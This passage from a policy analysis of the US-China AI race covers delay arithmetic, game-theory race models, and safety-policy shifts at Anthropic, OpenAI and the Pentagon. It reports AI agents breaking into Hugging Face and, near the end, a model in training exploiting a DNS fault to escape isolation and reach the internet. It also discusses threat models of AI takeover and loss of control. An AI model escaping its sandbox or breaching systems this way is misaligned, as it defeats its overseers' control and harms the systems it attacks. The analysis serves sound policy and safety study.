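The simplest calculation assumes that all American progress stops during a delay, that China keeps its previous pace, and that neither country learns from the other. The table shows how much of the lead each delay would use up under these assumptions. The last column uses 13 months, IFP's estimate of the lead without distillation.

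| Delay | Share of a 4-month lead | Share of a 7-month lead | Share of a 13-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 12% | 7% | 4% |
| Six weeks | 35% | 20% | 11% |
| Three months | 75% | 43% | 23% |
| One year | 300% | 171% | 92% |
| Two years | 600% | 343% | 185% |

On these assumptions, the delay premise holds for long delays but not for short pauses. A two-week pause would use up about an eighth of even the shortest lead, four months, so it would not erase the lead by itself. A delay of a year or two would be three to six times as long as that lead and would put China well ahead.

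A pause can do harm even if the United States stays ahead. In the earlier example of software repairs, a three-month pause would cut a seven-month lead to four months, and attackers would have an equally capable model while most systems were still exposed.

Few real proposals would stop all progress, though. In November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, a delay he called "very substantial", according to Freedom Bunker. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disagrees. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) explains that his group's model of AI progress suggests such a delay puts off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. If he is roughly right,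 the delay barely shortens the American lead, but it also gives the world almost no extra time to prepare. It may still be worthwhile as a way to protect one model against theft.

A waiting period would have a larger effect. Amodei wants Congress to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using each much more capable new model to build its successors. Lifland estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. These are middle values from a very uncertain forecast, and they assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. If China doesn't slow down as well, a delay of three and a half to five months would use up between 50 and 70 per cent of a seven-month lead.

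### Whether China would slow down too

An American delay might slow China too, because Chinese developers rely partly on American work, but the table leaves out this possibility. According to a ChinaTalk article, they distill American models, pick up American ideas, and can buy training data months later at a fraction of the original price. The article estimates that China is six or seven months behind and would be 13 or 14 months behind without this help.

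The effect of a delay on the lead depends on what the American laboratories postpone. If they keep improving their models but release them six months later, Chinese developers wait about six months longer for new models to learn from, and the real gap may stay the same or even grow. If the laboratories limit their research or compute, they give up part of the lead, but IFP's conversion implies that a laboratory that lost half its compute would fall back by only about three months. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could regulate alone and probably stay ahead.

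A follower can catch up with the leader by copying, but it needs its own research to overtake. Suppose that American progress stopped completely and that Chinese laboratories, relying only on their own research, were 13 months behind. After a year, they would be within a month of where the Americans stopped and could copy what remained. After two years, they would be about 11 months ahead. The seven-month figure therefore indicates how soon China could come close if the Americans stopped, and the 13-month figure is a better guide to how soon it could take the lead.

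This reasoning depends on the 13-month figure, which would shrink if China obtained many more chips. Companies are also trying to stop distillation, and ChinaTalk reports Anthropic's claim that early evidence shows a 90 to 99 per cent fall in the data that distillers collect from its models. If that lasts, the American lead should grow, but Chinese developers will depend less on American progress, so an American slowdown will slow them less.

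### The price of safety rules

Most of the safety laws that American legislators have debated would not delay research by anything like a year. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a 2025 essay on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander argues that their effect is far too small to lose America the race. He considers California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a proposed federal law. All three focus on a few duties for the largest developers, such as publishing a safety policy, protecting whistleblowers, and testing whether a model could help someone attack critical infrastructure or build a biological weapon.

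Alexander estimated the cost of the tests from the budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two non-profits that do similar work for about $5 million and $15 million a year. He assumed a company would spend $25 million because it pays higher salaries. He thought training GPT-6 would cost at least $25 billion, so the tests would add 0.1 per cent. People at AI laboratories told him that staff time, complexity and delay would make the real figure about ten times higher, or 1 per cent. He added another 1 per cent for what campaigners might ask for next, including outside audits and chips that report their location.

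He estimates that the United States has ten times as much compute as China, which he thinks gives it a lead of one to two years. If safety rules make training 2 per cent more expensive, American companies can train a model 9.8 times as large as China's best instead of ten times as large. By his conversion of compute into time, this shortens the lead by three to six days.

Chip export decisions matter far more in Alexander's calculation. He cites IFP's projection that the United States would add 31 times as much compute as China in 2026 if nobody smuggled chips, and ten times as much if smuggling continued. Direct sales of advanced chips to China could reduce the ratio to 1.7. Alexander finds it inconsistent to oppose safety rules because of China while supporting those sales. He also thinks the rules might help the United States, since better security keeps spies out and modest rules now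 could prevent a panicked overreaction after an accident.

The best reply is Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, which accepts most of these points but disputes how Alexander counts costs. Facebook's legal department has about 2,000 of the company's 80,000 employees, or 2.5 per cent, but it slows the business by much more than that because other people have to wait for it. Safety rules could slow AI research in the same way.

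This is a serious objection, because an extra expense reduces the lead once, while a slower pace keeps reducing it. But the slowdown would have to be large to end the lead within a few years. If rules made American progress 5 per cent slower and China kept its pace, a seven-month lead would last almost 12 years. With a 20 per cent slowdown, it would last just under three years. The essay doesn't estimate the slowdown, and nobody seems to have measured it.

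Alexander's figures cover only light rules, and several readers of Astral Codex Ten thought that he had left out the expensive proposals. One said that tracking the location of chips would mean redesigning how companies sell them and run data centres. Another mentioned limiting each training run to the compute of the previous generation, which would become more expensive with every chip a company added. A third distinguished light rules, which a country can adopt alone, from heavy ones, which make little sense without an international agreement.

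The argument is also weaker in a very close race. Strange Loop Canon points out that if AI begins to improve itself and China is just behind, every month matters, and that China's leaders could quickly change their minds about the importance of AGI. Alexander accepts that he could be wrong by a factor of ten and that there might be ten such rules. In that case, the rules would together roughly double the cost of training and cut the compute advantage from ten times to five. By his conversion, the US would lose four to seven months, which is as long as the lead Epoch measures. But nobody has shown that the laws he examined would cause a delay close to that long.

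### Amodei's proposal

Amodei made a much larger request in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), arguing that developers must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of better AI, and that the agents that broke into Hugging Face had shown what a badly controlled group of models could do. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable group might be able to take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

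He uses "pacing" to mean that companies would take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so. Research and training would continue. He believes a pause would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive or hack anyone and researchers could not learn much from them about those dangers. Researchers can learn a great deal from today's models. He thinks they could greatly reduce the risk of a disaster if slowing down gave them "an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability.

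The plan's first step is to give the evaluators roughly the same access as employees, which Anthropic committed to immediately. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments where the law makes such agreements difficult. Democratic governments would also try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as each side could check the other's compliance.

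Amodei insists that none of this should let China overtake the United States and its allies. *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* (The Indian Express) reports that he wants the American government to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, and that he supports stronger protection against model theft and distillation. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he also wants the government to act against smuggling and Chinese use of data centres abroad. According to Kumari, he accepts that the democracies by themselves can slow down only as far as the American lead allows.

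An extra year is longer than most estimates of the American lead. Anthropic argued in May 2026 that tighter controls on chips and distillation might produce a lead of 12 to 24 months, but the democracies would have to use all of it to gain the year or two that Amodei has in mind. In February 2025 he had proposed using export controls to stay two years ahead of China and devoting part of that time to safety, according to Xataka's *El CEO de Anthropic avisa*. Nineteen months later, the lead was still well under a year by most measures.

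Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks China is too far behind for pacing to threaten American dominance. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, complains that Amodei never explains what the United States must lead in, by how much or for how long. Without an answer, nobody can say how much of its lead the country could safely give up.

Others doubt that a year or two is enough. Amodei wrote in a second essay, on 30 November 2026, that the right choices could make the risks of AI very small. TheZvi objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. Lifland believes that making the risks very small will take many years, far longer than the American lead, and that the United States therefore probably needs an agreement with China.

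Amodei also wants an agreement, if the two sides can verify it, but he wants Washington to cut off the chips that China needs to catch up as well. China's commerce ministry responded to the September essay within two days and, by Stan's summary, called the plan a Cold War script. If Beijing refuses to slow down, the United States can gain at most the length of its lead, plus any time Chinese developers lose because they have less to copy.

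## Why racing can shorten safety margins

A developer with a lead has time for safety work, but a rival close behind gives it a reason not to use that time. How much testing and restraint the developer can risk depends on what the rival would do if the developer slowed down. Several economists and political scientists have used game theory to model races for dangerous technology.

### A race between two teams

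*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents one of the simplest models of an AI race. Teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

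A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 - e if a rival's AI succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. The paper calls e "enmity", a measure of how bad the rival's victory would be for the team. When e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1, it considers the rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows how capable the other is, and the leader's capability is higher by D (the paper writes Δ). The leader chooses safety s. If the follower accepts second place, the leader's AI succeeds with probability s, and the follower can expect (1 - e)s. To overtake, the follower must cut its own safety to just below s - D, and it can then expect a payoff of almost s - D. Overtaking is worthwhile when

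s - D > (1 - e)s

which simplifies to s > D/e. The leader can therefore afford safety of at most D/e, or 1 if D/e is larger than that. If it takes any more precautions, the follower will pass it by taking fewer.

With D = 0.2 and e = 1, the limit is 0.2. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the follower could win with a level just under 0.3. The follower would prefer the resulting 30 per cent chance of success to a victory for the leader, which would give it nothing. So the leader drops to 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. Doubling the lead to 0.4 would let the leader raise its safety level to 0.4, and so would halving e to 0.5.

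D measures a lead as a fraction of the time that full precautions would take, so the 80 per cent is not a forecast. With a seven-month lead, D would be about 0.29 if those precautions took two years and 0.58 if they took one. Nobody knows how long they would take for advanced AI, though Amodei's request for an extra year or two suggests that he thinks they would take longer than the present lead.

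The formula explains why people who worry about a race recommend such different policies. Export controls and protection against theft are meant to increase D, while agreements are meant mainly to reduce e. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and merging rival projects. They add that teams on better terms could agree to take more precautions than competition would allow.

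The paper assumes that every team has the same e, but its derivation uses only the follower's e. If the United States leads, its safety is limited by how much China fears an American victory, and America's fear of a Chinese victory has no effect. A policy that lengthens the American lead can therefore fail to raise safety if it also convinces China that the United States intends to dominate it. For example, if the lead D rises from 0.2 to 0.3 while China's e rises from 0.5 to 0.75, the limit on the leader's safety stays at 0.4.

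### More teams and more information

In the full model, each team has a random capability between zero and some maximum. When the maximum is high, skill matters more than risk-taking. The table shows the chance of disaster, calculated from the paper's formulas, when the maximum is 2, which is twice what a team could gain by dropping every precaution.

| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
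|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 0% | 60% | 20% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 19% | 67% | 44% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 23% | 67% | 45% |

When teams know one another's capabilities, adding teams makes the race more dangerous because it narrows the average gap between first and second place, from 0.67 with two teams to 0.33 with five. The exception is when teams know only their own capabilities and skill matters a great deal. Then only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

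More surprisingly, knowing more about capability can make teams less careful. A team that knows nothing about anyone's capability has to choose one level of safety for every situation, but a team that discovers a rival just behind it will cut its precautions. By this reasoning, public rankings that put Chinese models only a few months behind American ones could make developers less careful. However, when enmity and the importance of skill are both low, teams that know everyone's capability can be safer than teams that know only their own.

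### What later models change

In the 2013 model the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. In their model a state with a lead of d wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(-md)), where m is the "decisiveness" of the race. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55 per cent chance of winning when m is 1, and 88 per cent when m is 10. They find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety improves a state's chance of winning by more. They expect high decisiveness when a technology builds on an existing one and low decisiveness when researchers must search through many ideas. Training larger versions of a known AI design seems closer to the first case.

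This change also weakens the case against states knowing each other's capabilities. States may cut corners if they learn that they are almost level, but they may also feel less pressure to do so if they learn that they are far apart. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information is safer than private information except in highly decisive races. They cite Einstein, who said after the war that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known that the Germans would fail to build one. They also consider races in which the loser's AI can cause a disaster too. The danger grows as the loser's precautions matter more, because each state bears the full burden of its own precautions but shares the benefit with everyone.

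A longer lead does not always make a race safer either. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), two states learn more about a technology over time, and in each period they can deploy it or wait until they understand it better. If the states are only moderately hostile, or one is hopelessly behind, the trailing state waits, and the danger rises if it catches up. But if hostility is high and the trailing state is close enough for a gamble to succeed, it deploys an unsafe version because it has no other way to win. In that case, the danger falls if it catches up.

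Export controls that keep a hostile and capable China several months behind could therefore put it in the position where gambling on safety makes sense. The paper also finds that making a technology somewhat safer can increase the total risk, because states then deploy more powerful versions of it sooner. More hostility never reduces the risk in this model, so lowering hostility (e) is a more dependable way to make a race safer than increasing the technology's safety (D).

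In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) examine a different danger, that of developing the technology at all. In their model, two firms advance the technology until each decides to stop for good, and the risk of disaster at any moment depends on how advanced the leading firm is. Once both have stopped, the danger ends and they keep earning profits from what they have built. Fudenberg and Koh write about companies, but they say in a footnote that the model may also apply to the United States and China.

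If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond the point where the proportional gain in profit from advancing further equals the rate of disaster. Rivalry moves that point further out. In one of the paper's examples, a firm's profits grow as its technology improves, and being ahead may also win it a larger market share. With one set of illustrative values, firms with fixed market shares run a 22 per cent risk of disaster before they stop, while firms that compete for market share may run a risk of up to 78 per cent.

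The result changes if a firm takes time to notice that its rival has stopped. The firm that stops first loses ground in the meantime, and the danger continues. If detection is slow enough, both firms may keep racing until the disaster happens. Trust matters too, because each firm may suspect that the other would never stop. When trust is low, they always race to disaster. When trust is moderate, they may stop at once or race forever, depending on what each expects of the other. At this level, faster detection can make matters worse, because each firm would rather wait for proof that the other has stopped than stop first.

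Armstrong and colleagues write about a different kind of information from Fudenberg and Koh, so their views on whether information is dangerous need not conflict. Knowing that a rival is close behind can make a developer less careful, while knowing promptly that a rival has stopped makes it safer to stop. An agreement between the United States and China would therefore gain more from checking whether large training runs had stopped than from exchanging test scores.

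Two other papers disagree about whether fear of a disaster can restrain a race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes that the advantage of coming first makes players race however terrible the shared disaster would be. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that self-interest could instead lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. Either result is possible because a shared disaster deters a country only if holding back makes the disaster less likely. If a country expects its rival to build the same dangerous system a few months later, waiting would lose it the advantage of coming first without preventing the disaster.

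All these models treat each competitor as a single decision-maker weighing its own gains and losses. They also assume that a disaster would hurt everyone and that safety costs speed or profit. None of these assumptions is quite true of the United States and China. Companies build the AI systems while governments worry about war, and an official who thinks an AI disaster very unlikely will not respond to the risk as the players in these models do. Some safety work also improves the product, since customers want a coding agent that does what they ask, and a race gives nobody a reason to skip that work. Nobody has measured e, the decisiveness of the race, or the rate of disaster. The models are useful for working out whether a policy would raise or lower the danger, and under what conditions, but not for estimating how large the danger is.

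### The belief that makes racing dangerous

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) make a non-mathematical case against racing. They accept, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and put their own survival first. They argue that these beliefs, which justify a race, also make it extremely dangerous.

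One danger is a preventive attack by China, of the kind Mueller describes. The paper gives only three ways to avoid this. China might not realise what was at stake, but then it would not be racing and the United States would have no need to. The United States might keep its project secret, but enormous data centres are hard to hide. Or China might believe it could still win, which would require a race so close that neither side had time to spare for safety. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war.

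Another danger is losing control of the system. A system that could defeat every army in the world could also defeat the country that built it. A decisive advantage also requires the system to improve itself rapidly, which would leave the least time to develop ways of controlling it.

The last danger is to democracy. Whoever controlled the system, whether a company, a project leader or part of the security services, would have the same overwhelming advantage over other Americans as the United States had over China. The builders would also have worked fast and in secret, so voters and Congress would have had little chance to set limits.

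The point about control is the hardest to answer, because it follows almost directly from the claim that the system is so powerful. The argument about war has a gap, because China could develop advanced AI for commercial reasons, as much of its policy suggests, and realise only late that it had military consequences. The United States would then have a reason to get there first, while China would have seen no reason to attack. Much of the argument also does not apply to someone who accepts only a moderate version of the military premise, though that person has much less reason to race.

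A government could accept all three dangers and still race. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which Washington sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States does not. If Washington considers the two outcomes equally bad, it will build. But in the example, the 20 per cent chance is fixed. If American restraint, backed by inspections, cut that chance to below 10 per cent, holding back would be safer.

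### The case for racing, premise by premise

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, break the case for racing into four assumptions:

1. AGI is technically feasible soon.
2. A country that controls AGI while its competitors do not will gain a decisive strategic advantage.
3. A nation's security and prosperity depend on who gains that advantage.
4. Another country is racing to AGI or is likely to.

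They grant all four but argue that racing would still be a bad choice, because it could end in catastrophe in several separate ways. AI systems with the wrong goals might seize power, or a person or group might use obedient systems to do so. A rival might start a preventive war. Rapid change might damage one institution after another until society could no longer recover. People might also hand over decisions to machines bit by bit, because their competitors were doing the same, until nobody was in charge.

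Supporters of racing often answer that researchers will solve the alignment problem, the problem of making AI systems act as their designers intend. Solving it would, by itself, remove only the danger from systems with the wrong goals. Reducing the other dangers also requires laws, treaties and public debate, which take time and which better models can't speed up much.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that faster progress reduces how much safety researchers can learn from each model. If racing doubles the pace, researchers have half as long to study each generation before a more capable one replaces it. Some supporters of racing may argue that safety research needs powerful models to study, so slowing down would delay the research as well. Amodei said something similar about a pause in 2023, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that researchers learn from better models. But much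 safety research consists of tests for dangerous abilities, and a test is of little use if competition keeps a developer from stopping when a model fails it.

They dispute the second and fourth assumptions. They doubt that any single step in capability would give its owner a decisive advantage. Suppose AI progresses through numbered levels. A country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. The leader would therefore need a large lead, and theft or sabotage could prevent it from gaining one. Very rapid AI self-improvement could create such a lead, but it would also increase the risk that nobody controlled the result.

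On the fourth assumption, they wrote in July 2025 that no race to AGI was under way. Their evidence was that governments were investing little in frontier systems, researchers still moved between countries, and developers published many of their best models. Some of this evidence has weakened since, because Chinese laboratories now seem to be keeping their best models private. Like Arbel and Tokson, they also argue that American racing could cause the Chinese racing that was supposed to justify it, and this argument does not depend on that evidence. They take no position on what a country should do if it is certain that its rival will race regardless, because they think nobody can be certain of that.

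The paper summarises its argument by changing each country's payoffs. The table shows these payoffs from one country's point of view and adds the version in Katzke and Futerman.

| Step in the argument | Neither races | Only this country races | Both race | Only the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| After counting the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
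| After doubting the decisive advantage | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| After adding the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Katzke and Futerman | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The first two rows are a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that racing is no longer the dominant strategy in the third row, because a country that races alone does no better than if both held back. But racing still does no harm if the rival holds back, and it helps if the rival races (1 instead of 0). A government that is at all unsure its rival will hold back would therefore still race, even if it also doubts that winning would bring a decisive advantage.

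The fourth row does change it. Each country now prefers to hold back if it is confident enough that the other will too, which game theorists call a trust dilemma or stag hunt. With these payoffs, a country should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is greater than one in three. With Katzke and Futerman's payoffs, the threshold is one in nine, which is why they think inspections could work even if they were far from perfect. The exact fractions mean little, because Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum ask readers to rely only on the order of the payoffs.

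Both papers therefore depend on the claim that a country would be better off if nobody raced than if it raced alone. A government that expects to win safely and use its victory well will reject this claim, while one that expects to be attacked or to lose control of its own system will accept it. The tables show what the disagreement is about, but they can't be used to determine which government is right.

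### Whether a lead buys caution

Leopold Aschenbrenner agrees that a close race would be dangerous, but concludes that the United States should get further ahead. In *Situational Awareness*, he argues that a country with a comfortable lead could use some of that time to work on safety at the critical moment, whereas a two-month lead would leave no margin.

The two-team model supports him to some extent, since a leader with a larger D can take more precautions and still stay ahead. But D is the gap in capability before either team gives any up for precautions. Better chips, more compute and stronger security against spies all increase it. Skipping tests does not, because the leader would lose any ground it gained once it went back and ran them. The model therefore supports export controls and tighter laboratory security more than it supports removing safety rules.

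The model depends on the gap between the first and second teams, wherever they are. Every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, so the company in second place is often American too. A seven-month lead over China does not allow OpenAI to spend seven months on testing if Anthropic or Google is a few weeks behind. The companies presumably fear each other's success less than governments fear a foreign power's, which makes e smaller, but they still stand to lose customers and investors. The national lead would lead to more caution only if the companies agreed on a slower pace or the government imposed one.

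Katzke and Futerman would add that a lead long enough to leave time for safety may also be long enough to provoke an attack. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, argues in the RAND and University of Pennsylvania collection by Kreps and colleagues that faster development could aid stability rather than undermine it, for example by shortening the period in which one country is about to gain an advantage and the other is tempted to strike. If both countries reached advanced AI at nearly the same time, neither might fear the other for long.

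That would reduce the risk of war, but it would not reduce the risk of losing control of the systems and could increase it. Faster progress also makes restraint harder to arrange. If inspectors need three months to confirm that a rival has stopped, a country that stops first falls three months behind, and if progress is twice as fast, it falls twice as far behind in that time.

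## Safety decisions made under competitive pressure

In the race models, a developer with a rival close behind gives up precautions. Companies and officials usually published their reasons for the safety decisions they made in 2025 and 2026, and those reasons show how often competition played a part and who the competitor was. If Anthropic loosens a safety rule to compete with OpenAI, a longer American lead over China will not give it a reason to tighten the rule again. Stated reasons are imperfect evidence, because a company that fears losing customers may prefer to talk about national security, and an official who dislikes regulation may cite China because it is a convenient argument.

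### Anthropic's promise to pause

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, committed the company to having safeguards that matched any dangerous capability its models gained, such as helping to make a biological weapon. If the models improved faster than the safeguards, Anthropic had to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" (quoted in PC Gamer).

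Anthropic dropped that promise on 24 February 2026. The new version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists the safeguards that the company plans to adopt whatever others do, and separately lists more demanding ones that it thinks the whole industry needs. Anthropic will not promise to adopt the more demanding safeguards if other companies don't.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two cases. The first is when it has a "highly capable" model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to build one. (In the February version, "highly capable" roughly meant able to fit two years of AI progress at the 2018 to 2024 pace into one year.) Anthropic will then delay until it can argue convincingly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when every competitor with such a model has strong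 safety measures. Anthropic will then delay until its own are at least as good.

The first case closely resembles the leader's choice in the two-team model, where the size of the lead limits precautions. But Anthropic doesn't say how many months make a lead "significant", and the company in second place is often another American one, so the condition may never apply. The two cases also leave a large gap, because neither promise binds Anthropic if even one careless competitor has an equally capable model.

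Anthropic's stated reason was that if one company paused and the rest did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It added that this had not happened yet. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME, in a remark that Firstpost reprints, that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". According to Semafor, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulators' help.

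In a post explaining the change, Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons. Its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, but that did not prove they would help a real attacker, and laboratory trials took so long that better models were released before the results came in. No single company could provide some of the security it had planned for later models. The political climate had also shifted towards competitiveness and growth, and there had been little progress on safety in Washington. The post does not mention China, which may have contributed indirectly, since officials used it to justify that shift, but the direct reason was competition from other companies.

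The change dropped a promise about future models, which are the ones that might need a pause, but it did not remove any safeguard then protecting Anthropic's models. The company said it would maintain or improve its existing defences against its models helping people make chemical and biological weapons. It also promised a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, with outside review in some cases, and a public list of safety goals that it describes as ambitious but not binding.

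Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy warned that the company might withdraw important commitments if other developers did not make similar ones, but many people still understood its promise to stop as binding. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that many close observers think the company broke its word, and that some now consider every laboratory's safety commitments worthless. This could make a later agreement harder to reach. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, whether two firms stop or race to disaster depends on trust, and a company that has withdrawn one promise to stop will find it harder to convince a rival that it will keep the next one.

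Anthropic moved back slightly toward its earlier position in April 2026, when it revised the policy to make clear that it might pause in other cases too. It writes that it "would strongly consider pausing" in such cases, but does not specify what would trigger a pause. According to Fudan University, Anthropic has also proposed that the leading laboratories slow down together, while maintaining that a pause by one of them would achieve much less.

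### When a rival releases first

In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), OpenAI said it might adjust its safety requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. If it did, it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, determine that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective". Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the framework singled out this clause.

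The third condition may be easy to meet. Once one dangerous model is public, a second adds little danger, because anyone who wants to misuse such a model can already do so. Each company in turn could make that argument about its own release, and the total risk would still grow. The promise to stay more protective than the careless competitor also requires little if that competitor has almost no safeguards.

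Google DeepMind's 2025 framework recommends some safeguards for the industry as a whole, and states that Google's adoption of them may depend on whether other developers adopt them too.

Neither clause mentions China, and either could apply to an American or a Chinese rival. A Chinese open-weight model could easily trigger OpenAI's clause. Kimi K3, whose safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks, would be an obvious candidate if OpenAI judged it capable enough to count as high-risk. The least careful developer in either country could then influence how careful OpenAI is.

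OpenAI also showed signs of haste before any such release. The Decoder noted that the new framework followed reports that the company had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, but by August the company was rewriting it.

### The Pentagon and its suppliers

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth stated the trade-off between speed and safety more openly than any company has. In an AI strategy issued on 9 January 2026, he wrote that the Pentagon must accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect ...". He wanted the military to have the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. He also told officials to write permission for "any lawful use" into AI contracts within 180 days.

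"Alignment" is slightly ambiguous here, because officials also use it to mean agreement between offices. In the context of deploying AI, the more natural reading is that commanders should use systems before anyone is sure they will behave as intended. Hegseth's reason was a military race with America's adversaries, mainly China. He did not estimate either risk. The strategy left in place the Pentagon's 2023 rules on autonomous weapons, which require realistic testing and human judgement over the use of force.

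The demand for any lawful use soon led to a dispute with Anthropic. The company let the armed forces use Claude widely, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that choose and attack targets with no human involvement. Amodei argued that current models were not reliable enough for such weapons. Pentagon officials replied that they had no plans for either use, but that a supplier could not have a veto over lawful military operations. Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to drop the limits.

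Amodei refused. Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an adversary might use to sabotage American systems. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California suspended the measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation.

The officials' main reason was control of the military, and China was secondary. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, told CBS News that the armed forces had to be ready for what China was doing. Competition from OpenAI also weakened Anthropic's position. Within hours of Trump's order, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply models for classified work. Sam Altman said the agreement contained the same two prohibitions, but it also accepted lawful use as the general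 rule. He later admitted that the timing had looked "opportunistic and sloppy".

Anthropic published its new scaling policy on the same day that Amodei met Hegseth, but the policy and the dispute concerned different things. The policy governs when Anthropic will train and release its models, and the new version loosened a promise because of competitors. The dispute was about what a customer may do with the models, and Anthropic kept its limits at the risk of losing the whole federal government as a customer.

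### China as a reason to override state laws

The campaign against state AI laws is the clearest case of officials citing China to justify weaker rules. In November 2025 Trump wrote on social media that unless the US had a single federal standard, "China will easily catch us in the AI race". The executive order he signed on 11 December described a race with adversaries for supremacy and said that American companies must be free of "cumbersome regulation" to win it. The order created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and directed the Commerce Department to list those it found too burdensome. States that kept such laws could lose some federal broadband money.

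The companies also had commercial reasons to want the same thing, since one national rule is cheaper to follow than 50 different ones. OpenAI cited Chinese progress when it asked the White House for relief from state laws in March 2025, so its reasons included both China and business. Its position has since changed, and Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* reports that the company now lists state laws, alongside a federal framework, among the things that can help regulate AI.

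The campaign has had less effect than its language suggests. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and Mondaq's *America's AI Action Plan* warned in 2025 that the administration's tools might not free developers from state rules. Congress could override state laws, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act later in the month Trump issued his order.

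Competition with China is also a weak argument against laws of this kind. Scott Alexander estimates that the safety laws in California and New York would shorten the American lead by days. Many other state laws, such as those on hiring and insurance, do not apply to training frontier models.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI's behaviour after July 2026 is the best evidence that a company in a close race can still slow down. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, it stopped some work in which frontier models could run code or reach the internet, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. On 7 August it paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security standards, because tests suggested the model might have reached the Critical level in hacking.

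On 18 August OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning that prepares its models for release. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that the company's largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI restarted that run ten days later.

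In a later incident, on 20 September, a model in training used a fault in the system that looks up internet addresses to get around its isolation and gain limited internet access. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The company has since built a control room that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

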